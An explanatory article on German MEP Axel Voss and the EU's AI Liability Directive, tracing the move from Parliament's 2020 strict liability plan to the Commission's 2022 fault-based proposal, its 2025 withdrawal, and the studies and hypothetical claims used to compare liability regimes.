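# Axel Voss and the European Union's withdrawn AI Liability Directive

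## The proposed directive and Voss's earlier plan for strict liability, 2020 to 2023

Axel Voss is a German member of the European Parliament from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). From 2020 he tried to make it easier for people harmed by artificial intelligence (AI) to win compensation. He began with a plan for strict liability, which Parliament endorsed, and was later the member in charge of the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission, the European Union's executive, proposed in 2022. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and in October 2026 members of Parliament were still split over reviving it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

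### Fault, strict liability and opaque systems

The directive concerned non-contractual civil liability, the duty to compensate someone for harm when no contract between the two parties governs it. For example, a pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot has no contract with the company that runs it. Under the general rules of most member states, liability is fault-based, so the pedestrian must prove the damage, a fault (a negligent or intentional breach of a duty) and a causal link between the two. Under strict liability, the victim must still prove the damage and its cause but not fault, so even a careful owner can be liable. Many national laws already apply strict liability to cars, dangerous activities and animals, on the principle that whoever creates or maintains a risk to the public should pay for the harm that results.

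AI can make both fault and causation harder to prove in a fault-based claim. Several companies may have built, trained, updated and run the same system, and an outsider can seldom tell which of them controlled the risk or what that company did wrong. The company running the system can also argue that the system acted autonomously, outside the company's control. To prove causation, the victim has to connect a particular human act or omission to a particular output of the system, and that output to the injury. Even an expert may be unable to trace the first connection through the software's internal workings.

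The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) added that high costs before a case starts, and longer proceedings, may deter victims from suing at all. Judges may also stretch old rules case by case to reach a just result, so that companies cannot predict the outcome or insure against it. In a 2020 survey that the Commission cited, 43% of the companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an obstacle, more than named any other external obstacle.

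### Parliament's plan of 2020

In May 2020 Voss, the EPP group's spokesman on legal affairs, presented a draft report on AI liability to Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI). He wanted few changes to existing law, because he thought product liability law could deal with manufacturers and ordinary fault rules with hackers. In the draft, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, Voss (2020) argued that the law had a gap in dealing with whoever decides to use an AI system and benefits from it, because a bystander could rarely prove that party's fault. He compared that party to the owner of a car or a pet. Self-driving cars and parcel drones "endanger an unpredictable number of innocent people", he said in the EPP Group's *Strict liability rules for high-risk Artificial Intelligence systems* (2020), though he also warned against burdening systems that pose no heightened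 risk.

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted the resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Only the Commission can formally propose most EU laws, so Parliament used its treaty right to request a proposal and attached a complete draft regulation, the kind of EU law that applies directly in every member state.

Under Article 4 of that text, the operator of a high-risk AI system is liable for any harm the system causes, even if the operator proves it was diligent or the system acted on its own. The only exception is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event.

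The plan defines two kinds of operator. The frontend operator has some control over the risk and benefits from the system's operation, as a firm with a fleet of delivery drones does. The backend operator continuously shapes the technology and supplies data and essential support, and the plan covers it only where product liability law does not. If there are several operators, the victim can claim the whole sum from any of them, and they then split the cost according to how much control each had.

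Parliament used "high risk" to mean a significant potential for an autonomous system to cause harm at random and beyond what people can reasonably expect. The AI Act, the EU's later safety law for AI, would give the term a different meaning. An annex was to list every high-risk system, and the Commission was to review the list at least every six months. Voss's draft list covered drones, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management, autonomous robots and cleaning machines in public places. It did not include software that screens job applicants or borrowers.

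The adopted text would have made claims easier in exchange for capping compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or for significant immaterial harm that leads to a verifiable economic loss. Everyone harmed by a single operation of the same system would have shared the cap. If an autonomous vehicle injured four people in one crash and each had losses of €1 million, each would receive €500,000. Parliament recognized that this would be a problem in mass accidents and suggested that member states set up temporary compensation funds for them.

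To cover these amounts, frontend operators would have to insure the system's operation, much as car owners must insure their cars, and backend operators would have to carry business or product liability insurance. Parliament did not want a publicly funded EU scheme to fill gaps in insurance, although it conceded that insurers had little claims data for pricing the risk.

For every other AI system, Article 8 kept liability based on fault but made the operator responsible for disproving it. The operator could do this by showing either that the system had started without their knowledge despite all reasonable precautions, or that they had taken care in choosing a suitable system, putting it into service properly, monitoring it and installing the available updates. National law would continue to set the amounts payable in these cases, without the resolution's caps.

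### The Commission's proposal of 2022

The Commission's proposal, published on 28 September 2022, departed from Parliament's request. It kept liability based on fault, as each country's law defines it, and only made parts of a claim easier to prove. It was also a directive, which member states write into their own law, whereas Parliament had asked for a regulation. Member states could keep or adopt rules more favourable to victims, including strict liability.

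The proposal covered damage caused by an AI system's output or its failure to produce one. It did not cover cases where a person acted on a system's advice. The Commission considered such cases no harder to prove than those without AI, because the harm traces back to a human decision. A doctor who followed a program's wrong diagnosis would therefore probably have fallen outside the new rules.

The AI Act obliges companies to keep documents and logs on high-risk AI systems but gives an injured person no right to see them. Under Article 3 of the proposed directive, someone considering a lawsuit would first ask for this evidence from the provider (the company that develops and supplies the system) or the professional user (called the deployer in the final AI Act). If refused, they could ask a court to order disclosure, but they had to present enough facts to make their claim plausible. The court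 could order only what was necessary and proportionate, and could protect trade secrets. It could order companies other than the defendant to disclose evidence only if the claimant had first made all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant. If a defendant disobeyed an order, the court would presume the breach of duty that the missing evidence was meant to prove, though the defendant could rebut that presumption.

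Article 4 contained the presumption of causality, the best-known part of the proposal. It helped with only one of the two connections described above, the one from the defendant's fault to the system's output. A court would presume that connection under three conditions:

1. The claimant has proved the defendant's fault, or the court has presumed it because the defendant withheld evidence. The fault must be the breach of a duty meant to protect against the very kind of damage that occurred.
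2. The circumstances make it reasonably likely that the fault influenced the output.
3. The claimant has proved that the output, or its absence, led to the damage.

Suppose a company lets a cleaning robot leave the area its operating rules allow, and the robot injures someone outside it. If the injured person proves the breach and shows that the robot's movement caused the injury, the court presumes that the breach led to the movement, unless the company shows that the breach could not have done so. The presumption would not apply if the company had merely failed to register the robot with an authority, because registration does not affect how the robot moves.

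Only certain breaches of the AI Act counted as fault for this purpose when the claim was against the provider of a high-risk system. These breaches concerned the quality of training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and the duty to correct or recall a faulty system. A claimant suing a professional user could rely on the user's failure to follow the instructions or monitor the system, or on the user's use of irrelevant input data.

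Several exceptions narrowed the presumption further. For a high-risk system, it did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove causation. For any other system, it applied only if the court found that proving causation would be excessively difficult for the claimant. It applied to a private person using AI at home only if that person had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so.

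The Commission's proposal was much more modest than Parliament's plan, even for ordinary systems. Parliament would have made the operators of those systems disprove fault, whereas the Commission left victims to prove it. The Commission offered court-ordered disclosure only for high-risk systems, so someone harmed by any other system would have had to prove the breach without the proposal's main tool for finding it.

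Only Article 5 of the proposed directive dealt with strict liability. It required the Commission to report, five years after the deadline for writing the directive into national law, on whether operators of certain AI systems should be liable without fault and whether they needed insurance. Member states would have had two years to meet that deadline, so the report could have come as late as seven years after the directive took effect.

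The Commission had considered going further. Its impact assessment compared three options: easing the burden of proof alone, combining this with strict liability and compulsory insurance for systems with a particular risk profile, and a staged approach that would ease the burden of proof first and review the other measures later. The staged approach scored highest. The Commission pointed to differences between national legal traditions and said that AI products that could endanger the public were not yet widely on sale. It rejected reversing the burden of proof because greater exposure to liability might hamper innovation and slow the uptake of AI.

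Opinion in the Commission's consultation, which drew 233 responses, leaned towards strict liability. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported it with compulsory insurance, while most business respondents called strict liability disproportionate. Parliament's resolution had already described dangerous systems as "very rare", but Parliament wanted rules in place before they spread. It largely agreed with the Commission on the facts but disagreed about when to legislate.

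### What the revised Product Liability Directive covers

The Commission presented the AI Liability Directive as a package with a revision of the EU's 1985 law on defective products. The revision became law, and the later dispute over the directive's withdrawal is largely about whether the revised law is enough. The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), treats software as a product, whether it is stored on a device or runs in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer.

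Under the product rules, a manufacturer is liable without fault, but only if the product is defective, meaning that it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Under Parliament's 2020 plan, an operator would have been liable for harm from a high-risk system whether or not the system had a defect. The product rules require the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. However, a court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds relevant evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. Manufacturers are not liable for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific knowledge, though member states may restrict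 this defence. They are liable for defects that arise later through software or updates under their control. National law cannot cap the compensation.

The directive compensates only damage suffered by natural persons, so a company cannot recover its own losses. The damage must be death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss or corruption of data not used for work. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim on their own. In *Agents IA* (2026), the French trade publication ActuIA applied these limits to AI agents, writing that a business that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

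The list of defendants follows the supply chain, starting with manufacturers of products and components. For goods from outside the EU, it also includes importers, the manufacturer's authorised representatives and, in some cases, warehousing and delivery firms. Distributors and online platforms can be liable if they fail to name a responsible company in the EU. Someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back into circulation counts as its manufacturer, as does a firm that develops a system for its own use. But an employer, hospital or bank that only uses a system bought from someone else is not on the list.

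The AI Liability Directive would have helped with claims outside the product liability rules, though only by making them easier to prove. It covered claims against anyone at fault, by any victim, including companies, for any damage that national law compensates. For example, an employer's screening software might reject a job applicant because of her ethnic origin. She has no claim under the product rules, which do not cover discrimination. National law may give her a claim against the employer, and the directive could have helped her obtain evidence and prove the link between the employer's fault and her rejection. Without it, she depends on any help with proof that other laws offer.

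According to the European Parliament's summary of *Liability for defective products* (2024), the new product liability rules entered into force on 8 December 2024, member states have until 9 December 2026 to write them into national law, and they apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

### The rapporteur and the wait for the AI Act

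Parliament gave the AI Liability Directive to JURI, with Voss as rapporteur. A rapporteur drafts the committee's position, usually as a set of amendments to the Commission's text, and can also propose rejecting the text. Other members can propose amendments too, and the committee votes before the full Parliament does. The rapporteur also leads Parliament's negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Both institutions had to approve the directive, so Voss could influence its content but could not get it adopted on his own.

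Parliament substantially changed Voss's 2020 draft report. He had proposed capping compensation at €10 million for death and injury and €2 million for property damage, but Parliament cut the caps to €2 million and €1 million. It also partly allowed compensation for non-material harm, which he had excluded. Voss had trusted insurers to develop suitable products on their own, whereas the adopted text warned that leaving compulsory cover entirely to the market would probably lead to disproportionately high premiums. Parliament kept his proposals for strict liability for high-risk systems and a reversed burden of proof for other systems.

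Work on the 2022 proposal soon stopped because the proposal depended on the AI Act, which was still under negotiation. It took its definitions of an AI system, a provider and a high-risk system from the Act, and Article 4 identified breaches by the draft Act's article numbers, in square brackets. Any change to the duties in those articles would have changed what a victim had to prove. *Artificial intelligence liability directive*, a February 2023 briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reported that academics and interested groups were already questioning whether the regime would be effective, fit the AI Act or hold back innovation. Members suspended their discussions until the AI Act's adoption, according to *AI liability directive*, the Parliament's running history of the file. Two advisory bodies delivered opinions in 2023, the European Economic and Social Committee in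 January and the European Data Protection Supervisor in October. The AI Act did not reach its final form until June 2024.

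## Work restarts in Parliament and the Commission announces a withdrawal, July 2024 to May 2025

Once the AI Act was final, the Commission could fill in the references to it that the liability proposal had left in square brackets. On 24 July 2024 it sent governments an updated text, *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The update adopted the Act's final terms, such as "deployer" instead of "user", but kept the 2022 proposal's fault-based approach.

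### The research service's study

JURI had asked Parliament's research service to re-examine the impact assessment behind the proposal. The service commissioned an outside legal scholar, Philipp Hacker, and published his study on 19 September 2024. In *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, Hacker (2024) found the Commission's range of options and its analysis of costs and benefits incomplete, particularly on strict liability. *Tackling AI liability*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters, lists the options he thought the Commission had neglected, including a regulation, strict liability with capped compensation, and a reversed burden of proof that the defendant could still rebut. Parliament had asked for all three in 2020.

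Hacker concluded that the directive was still necessary alongside the revised Product Liability Directive, according to the Inside Privacy blog post *The EU considers changing the EU AI Liability Directive*, but he recommended substantial changes. He proposed a regulation on liability for software in general, to match the scope of the product rules. A category of "high-impact" systems would replace the AI Act's high-risk list and add autonomous vehicles, more kinds of insurance software and general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. The regulation would also cover private users of AI, and harms such as discrimination, purely financial loss and the climate effects of large models.

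Hacker discussed a mixture of fault and strict liability. Anyone responsible for a system that the AI Act bans would be strictly liable for the damage it caused, with no chance of rebuttal. For other systems, he generally supported the Commission's rebuttable presumptions but wanted to close a gap in them. The presumption of causality linked the defendant's fault to the system's output, so it was of little use when the fault came after the output. For example, if a delivery robot turns onto a crowded pavement and the employee monitoring it fails to stop it, the company can show that the robot had already chosen its route, so the employee's lapse did not influence that choice. Hacker proposed a further presumption for such failures of human oversight.

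He also wanted to make evidence easier to get. A claimant who was not a competitor of the company would only have to show that damage had occurred and that an AI system was involved. Where several companies in a supply chain were liable, one option was to presume they owed equal shares, and another was to ban contracts in which smaller firms gave up their right to recover money from their suppliers. Linklaters called some of these ideas "extremely far-reaching and controversial", because strict liability and a regulation would interfere heavily with national law.

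### Governments' doubts

Hungary chaired the Council's meetings in the second half of 2024 and asked governments for comments on the disclosure rules and the presumption of causation. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), dated 17 October, contains replies from 14 of the 27 member states. France asked that negotiations not resume. It said that most member states had expressed major reservations about continuing at a meeting on 17 May 2024, and that French judges could already order evidence before a trial and presume causation. Sweden wanted the presumption deleted because Swedish courts evaluate evidence freely, without statutory rules on what it proves. Finland strongly opposed disclosure before a lawsuit and had seen no sign that its ordinary procedures would fail people harmed by AI.

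Other governments doubted that the text would do much for victims. Austria called the relief minimal and questioned how much the directive would matter in practice alongside the product rules. Czechia already had several kinds of strict liability, for example for vehicles and business operations, and feared that a special fault-based regime for AI would overshadow them. Belgium found the rules too complicated for the benefit they offered and would have preferred to deal with AI in the Product Liability Directive. It also objected that the text excluded harm caused by human decisions based on AI advice, since a company could escape the rules by having an employee approve the output without scrutiny.

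The Netherlands shared the aims of the proposal but argued that the conditions it set would make claims harder under Dutch law. It gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby chair. The AI may have failed to recognise the chair, or the steering may have failed after the AI recognised it. To benefit from the presumption, the claimant would first have to prove that the AI was the cause, which an outsider could hardly do. The Dutch government wanted the presumption to cover the whole link between the fault and the damage. It proposed workshops on concrete cases before any redrafting.

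Of the more favourable replies, only Croatia's accepted the presumption as proposed. Italy would accept it if it did not become disguised strict liability, and Lithuania if it had fewer conditions. Poland worried that people harmed by systems outside the high-risk category would get too little protection. Latvia cited Hacker's study when it suggested considering strict liability, particularly for banned systems. Denmark used the same study to argue that the directive should cover only high-risk systems, because broader rules would press makers of low-risk software to pay for safeguards designed for dangerous systems.

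Adoption required the votes of at least 15 governments, so the directive would have failed if the reluctant majority that France described had withheld its votes. Governments with reservations might still have voted for it, though, and several were asking for a simpler text. But they disagreed about how to change it. Sweden and Finland wanted less interference with their courts, while Belgium and the Netherlands wanted more help for claimants, so a compromise that satisfied one pair could easily have put off the other.

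### Voss's timetable and consultation

Members of Parliament were also divided, and when JURI discussed the proposal on 5 December 2024, they disagreed about whether the EU needed to harmonise liability for AI at all, according to Parliament's running history of the file.

Voss nevertheless planned a full legislative procedure. His assistant, Kai Zenner, published the schedule on 21 January 2025, according to Stieffatre's *Timetable for AI liability directive coming into focus*. Voss would present a draft report on 4 June, members would table amendments in July, and a second consultation would follow in October. JURI was to vote in January 2026 and the full Parliament in February. Poland, which had just taken over the Council presidency, also wanted to continue work on the file. On 30 January, JURI held a hearing that included a presentation of Hacker's study.

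The first consultation opened on 3 February and was to run until 17 March. Voss asked companies and others whether AI posed legal problems that existing rules did not cover, whether liability rules harmed innovation, and whether the directive should become a regulation. The last question was leading. In its introduction, quoted in Kroet's *EU lawmaker canvasses business to weigh scope AI liability rules*, Voss told respondents that companies would face "27 very different liability regimes" under the Commission's directive, and that this would widen the lead of large non-EU technology companies.

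Voss had not committed to the Commission's text. On 28 January he told members of IMCO, the internal market committee, that if they could not create added value for businesses, consumers or member states, "we will consider dropping it", according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

### The withdrawal notice of 11 February 2025

Less than two weeks after the consultation opened, the Commission listed the directive among the proposals it intended to withdraw, giving as its reason "no foreseeable agreement". The list appeared in the annexes to the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2025* (2025), which are dated 11 February. The Commission presented the programme to Parliament the next day. It said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose another approach. The proposal remained formally pending until October.

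Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the programme, said the Commission had reviewed the progress of every file on the list. Some had been stuck for many years, and the Commission had "serious doubt" that they would move in 2025. He also called the list an invitation to debate. Kroet reports in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* that Šefčovič said the Commission could keep a proposal if Parliament and the Council committed to working on it extensively over the following year.

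His account fits the governments' comments better than it fits events in Parliament, where much of the delay had come from waiting for the AI Act and Voss had a schedule and an open consultation. But Šefčovič's offer also depended on the Council, and Euronews' *European Parliament to grill Commission over ditched AI liability rules* reported that the governments' working party had no plans to discuss the withdrawal.

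At the AI Action Summit in Paris, just before the programme came out, US Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's digital rules as a barrier to innovation. Datta and Hartmann (2025), in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*, immediately offered a different explanation for the withdrawal by linking it to his criticism. They reported that the Commission had added the directive to the withdrawal list in the final version of the programme. If so, the decision came late, but this would not show that Vance caused it, because the Commission was changing other entries at the same time. An earlier Commission draft of the annexes lists a proposal on standard-essential patents as pending and leaves out one on access to financial data. The final list of pending proposals includes the financial data proposal but not the patent one.

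The Commission also had reasons to drop the directive before Vance spoke. The previous May, France had said that most governments were reluctant. Industry associations had called for withdrawal two weeks before the speech, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was promising to "cut red tape" at the same summit. The order of events does not show whether the speech tipped a decision that was already close or made no difference.

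Voss blamed lobbying and said that the Commission had caved in. He told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "Big Tech firms are terrified" of being held accountable for harm. The industry associations' statements show what they wanted and when they asked for it, but not why the Commission agreed.

### Whether the directive was necessary

Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" and predicted "a Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech". He argued that 27 national legal systems would now govern claims and that European start-ups and smaller companies would suffer most. In a cross-border case, the law of the country where the damage occurs normally applies, so a company selling across the EU has to understand its exposure in each market. A large company can pay for legal advice on this more easily than a small one. The Commission had cited an estimate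 that targeted harmonisation would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market.

However, the proposal left so much to national law that it would have harmonised much less than this argument implies. Peter Craddock, a lawyer at Keller and Heckman, told IAPP that victims of discrimination by an AI system could already sue under national law, and that differences between countries did not usually lead to massively different outcomes.

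Kosma Złotowski, a Polish member of the conservative ECR group, led the opposition as IMCO's rapporteur. In a draft opinion of January 2025 he called the directive "premature and unnecessary". He wanted to see the full effect of the revised Product Liability Directive first and said that new legislation would hurt business. Andreas Schwab, a German member of Voss's own EPP group, made a similar case about the AI Act. Kroet reported in *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules* that Schwab proposed concentrating on that law and looking again in two years.

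Voss replied that the AI Act tries to prevent harm, whereas liability rules apply only after harm has happened. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green in JURI, made the same distinction in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (2025). The argument for waiting is stronger when applied to the product liability rules, which do compensate victims. But those rules did not yet apply, so it would take years of court cases to find out which harms they left uncovered.

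Svenja Hahn, a German member of the liberal Renew group, went further than Złotowski. She told IMCO in January that stakeholders knew of no case that existing law would not cover, and in April that product liability and national tort law gave consumers enough ways to claim. In CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025), dated 7 April, civil society groups answered with examples that fall outside the product liability rules: a consumer discriminated against by an insurer's AI system and a citizen who loses welfare benefits because of a risk assessment.

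Lagodinsky gave further examples: damage to professional tools, mismanaged deployment, and harm from applications that private individuals build with generative AI. He also mentioned companies that fail to instruct users properly, but this example is weaker because poor instructions can make a product defective under the product rules.

Hahn and her critics were partly addressing different questions. National law generally lets the insurer's customer sue, which supports Hahn. But the letter's signatories considered it very difficult, if not impossible, for most people to prove such a claim. EU equality law does already ease the burden of proof in some discrimination cases, as Czechia had pointed out. The letter's examples were types of situation rather than claims that courts had rejected, and Czechia had complained that nobody yet had experience with such cases. The workshops that the Netherlands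 proposed might have tested both positions.

Industry objected mainly to the complexity the directive would add. In MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025), a statement of 29 January, associations representing "companies of all sizes" said that the directive would add legal uncertainty to an already complex framework and that its added value was unclear. AmCham EU's *Industry calls for the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* (2025) warned that overlapping rules would hinder innovation and disrupt established business practices. The associations' opposition counts against Voss's claim that he was defending smaller companies, although it cannot show what most small firms thought.

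Voss and the civil society groups replied that liability rules create no paperwork, because a company does not have to meet them before selling a product. The groups added that replacing 27 regimes with one would simplify the law. This answers the complaint about administrative burden, but not Denmark's point that companies may change their behaviour, and spend money, to avoid being sued. Supporters of the directive saw that as part of its purpose, since the Commission had argued that effective liability rules give companies an incentive to comply with safety law.

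### Virkkunen in JURI and the letter with Benifei

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the withdrawal to JURI on 9 April. She said that member states would have implemented a directive in different ways and that she favoured regulations, which apply uniformly. She also wanted to implement the AI Act fully and simplify the existing digital rules before proposing more, according to Kroet's *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*. Voss answered that simplification was a trend, but liability rules were "needed anyway to create a true digital single market".

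Hacker had recommended a regulation instead of a directive, and Voss had asked about one in his consultation. Virkkunen's objection was therefore as much a reason to change the proposal's form as to abandon it. But a regulation would have been harder to get through the Council, since France and Sweden already thought the directive interfered too much with national procedure. Lagodinsky told Virkkunen he was "very puzzled" by the withdrawal, while Hahn and Diego Solier, a Spanish ECR member, supported it.

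The same day, MLex's *AI Liability Directive withdrawal in EU triggers concern over legal gaps* (2025) published a letter from Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had been one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act. They warned that without common rules on civil claims, the law would fragment and people harmed by AI could lose protection. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect* reports that they asked von der Leyen, Virkkunen and Michael McGrath, the consumer affairs commissioner, to save the directive by updating it as part of a package of digital simplification measures, a Commission priority, due at the end of the year.

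### IMCO's two decisions

IMCO had only an advisory role, but its decisions showed how little support Voss had on the centre-right. On 18 February its coordinators, who organise the committee's business on behalf of the political groups, voted to keep working on the directive despite the Commission's announcement. Złotowski welcomed the withdrawal at the committee's meeting that day. He remained in charge of the committee's opinion, and the draft, which called for rejecting the directive, remained under consideration.

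The full committee adopted its opinion on 20 May by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The opinion kept Złotowski's description of the directive as premature and unnecessary and called on JURI to propose rejecting it. The February vote had settled only whether the committee would keep examining the file, and the groups that wanted to drop the proposal had a majority on the substance. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, which wrongly dates the opinion to 24 February, names the EPP, Renew and the right-wing Patriots among those groups. The opinion did not bind JURI, but Voss's own group now opposed him in the committee, two weeks before his draft report was due.

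## The 2025 working document and the case for strict liability

In a 2025 working document for JURI, Voss argued that strict liability should replace the Commission's fault-based design. Rapporteurs use working documents to open a discussion, and members do not amend them or vote on them, so this one committed only Voss. Parliament's history of the file does not list the document. Its date, its account of the consultation and the details of its proposal (who would pay, for which systems and for which harm) remain unconfirmed.

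Others argued for a new liability law under their own names, and Voss may not have shared all their reasons. His digital policy adviser, Kai Zenner, focused on how companies in a supply chain should share the cost of harm. Andrea Bertolini, a professor of private law, recommended strict liability in a study for JURI. Both wanted uniform rules across the EU but disagreed about whom victims should be able to sue.

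### Zenner's proposals

In *AI Liability Directive: Why the EU needs it*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons (2025) set out Zenner's case in June. He argued that large technology companies pass the risk of AI down to smaller customers. In an article for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, he gave the example of a start-up that adapts a large developer's model for a particular use. To get the model, the start-up may have to agree to be liable for any harm the adapted version causes.

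Zenner's remedy was joint and several liability along the supply chain. As in Parliament's 2020 plan, a victim could claim the whole sum from any responsible company. The companies would then split the cost, equally by default. A ban on unfair contract terms would stop a developer from using its market power to push its share back onto the customer. Hacker had discussed both the equal shares and the ban in 2024.

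Neither text mentions strict liability. In the CEPA article, which he wrote in a personal capacity, Zenner wanted AI companies to disclose evidence so that small claims would be cheaper to prove. He was thinking of claims over discrimination, damage to reputation and automated decisions, where the sums are usually low but the political stakes are high. Disclosure is most useful when the victim has to prove fault, so his proposals would fit an improved version of the 2022 directive at least as well as a strict liability regime.

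A commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025), set out a more detailed plan two weeks after the withdrawal announcement. It called for a regulation that would reverse the burden of proof, with lighter demands on victims of riskier systems, and keep automatic strict liability for systems that the AI Act bans. Developers of the underlying models would share liability. The law would also compensate for damage to professional property, intellectual property and personality rights, as well as for discrimination and large-scale disinformation. It is hard to see how a court would calculate one person's loss from large-scale disinformation.

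Zenner and CEPS both cited an estimate that new liability rules could add up to €498.3 billion to the EU economy. It comes from an assessment that Parliament's research service published on 25 September 2020, less than a month before Parliament adopted Voss's first plan. Parliament's 2020 resolution lists the assessment among its sources. *EPRS’s New Study on Civil Liability Regime for AI*, an article on AI-Regulation.com, quotes the central passage. By 2030, EU action on liability could add €54.8 billion by increasing AI research and development. The total reaches €498.3 billion only if it includes broader effects, such as fewer accidents. These effects make up about €443 billion, or 89% of the total.

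The assessment appeared two years before the Commission's proposal, so it did not measure that directive's likely effects. The Commission's estimate for targeted harmonisation was at most €1.1 billion, though this covered only the value of the AI market. The €498.3 billion estimate also depends on liability rules preventing accidents, and Bertolini found no evidence that product liability had made companies invest more in safety. He credited safety legislation and companies' concern for their reputation instead. Strict liability for operators might work differently, but his finding is a reason to treat the larger estimate with caution.

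### Bertolini's study

Parliament published the study, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), on 24 July 2025. Bertolini found the argument over gaps in existing law misleading. General liability law is flexible enough to cover most new kinds of harm, so victims of AI usually have some possible claim. But neither victims nor companies can predict how a court will apply that law, and courts in different countries may apply it differently. Germany already had legislation on automated driving, and Italy was considering a bill on AI. Bertolini expected such national laws to become harder to replace the longer the EU waited.

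Bertolini did not think the revised Product Liability Directive would solve the problem. Claimants had brought few cases under the 1985 rules and won even fewer. The revision makes a claim easier to prove but still requires a defect, and unsafe design should be rare in a heavily regulated economy. AI can cause harm despite careful design, and he wanted those who profit from it to pay for that harm. He also objected that the product rules exclude damage to the defective product itself, which may be the biggest loss when an autonomous machine crashes.

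Bertolini was even more critical of the Commission's 2022 proposal. Its presumption covered only part of the causal chain, and claimants had to prove a lot before they could use it. The proposal also treated fault as the breach of a specific duty, which fits poorly with fields such as medical malpractice, where courts assess how the professional behaved in the particular case. He predicted that judges would fall back on familiar national rules, especially those on strict liability, and largely ignore the directive.

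He compared four options and ranked strict liability for high-risk systems first, ideally in a regulation. A revised directive with a clearly defined fault rule for those systems came second, and withdrawal came third. He ranked keeping the 2022 text last because it would preserve the differences between countries and hinder a better law later. MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025) summed up his view of the directive as "even worse than having no legislation in place at all".

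The study therefore supported Voss's remedy but not the proposal he had been defending. Opponents of the directive could also cite it, since it implied that withdrawing the proposal was better than adopting it unchanged. However, both of Bertolini's preferred options involved rewriting the 2022 proposal, which was possible only if it was not withdrawn.

Under Bertolini's strict liability rule, a single operator would compensate the victim. He defined the operator as whoever controls the system and benefits economically from its use, a definition he took from Parliament's 2020 plan. That plan allowed for several operators and let the victim choose among them, but Bertolini wanted one defendant so that the victim would not have to work out which company's contribution had caused the harm. The operator could recover money from other companies in the supply chain and cover the rest through insurance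 and higher prices. Courts would have little need for disclosure orders or presumptions, because nobody would have to prove fault.

As an alternative, he suggested replacing "operator" with the AI Act's terms "provider" and "deployer". This would make EU law more consistent but somewhat less simple, because the provider and the deployer are usually different companies and the law would have to state which of them pays first.

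Bertolini based his recommendation partly on what he called broad expert consensus. He overstated the agreement, since Hacker and CEPS had both supported automatic strict liability only for banned systems.

### Two claims under four sets of rules

Two invented cases show what the choice of rules would mean for victims.

In the first, a public hospital uses a program that reads lung scans and clears those it considers healthy, without a doctor looking at them. It clears a scan that shows a tumour. The patient's treatment starts nine months late, and the delay costs her €80,000 in lost earnings and care. The program's instructions rule out images from an older type of scanner, but the hospital used one.

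In the second example, a company uses a program to sort job applications. The program misreads a foreign degree and rejects an applicant before anyone sees her file. She stays out of work and loses €30,000 in pay. The program's instructions tell employers to check a sample of rejections by hand, but the company never did.

The example assumes that both programs count as high-risk, that they came onto the market after the new product liability rules began to apply, and that the AI Act's duties for such systems are in force. In reality, a 2026 amendment postponed those duties, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

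| Rules | What the patient must prove (€80,000) | What the applicant must prove (€30,000) |
|---|---|---|
| National fault law | The hospital's fault, the link from that fault to the missed tumour, and the link from the missed tumour to her loss | The employer's fault, the link from that fault to the rejection, and the link from the rejection to her loss, if national law compensates such a loss at all |
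| 2022 proposal | The hospital's fault, with help from disclosure, and the link from the missed tumour to her loss | The employer's fault, with help from disclosure, and the link from the rejection to her loss, again only if national law compensates it |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | A defect in the program, her injury, and the link between them; she can sue the provider but not the hospital | No claim, because her loss is purely financial |
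| Strict liability on a single operator | Her loss and the link from the missed tumour to it | Her loss and the link from the rejection to it, if the law covers purely financial loss |

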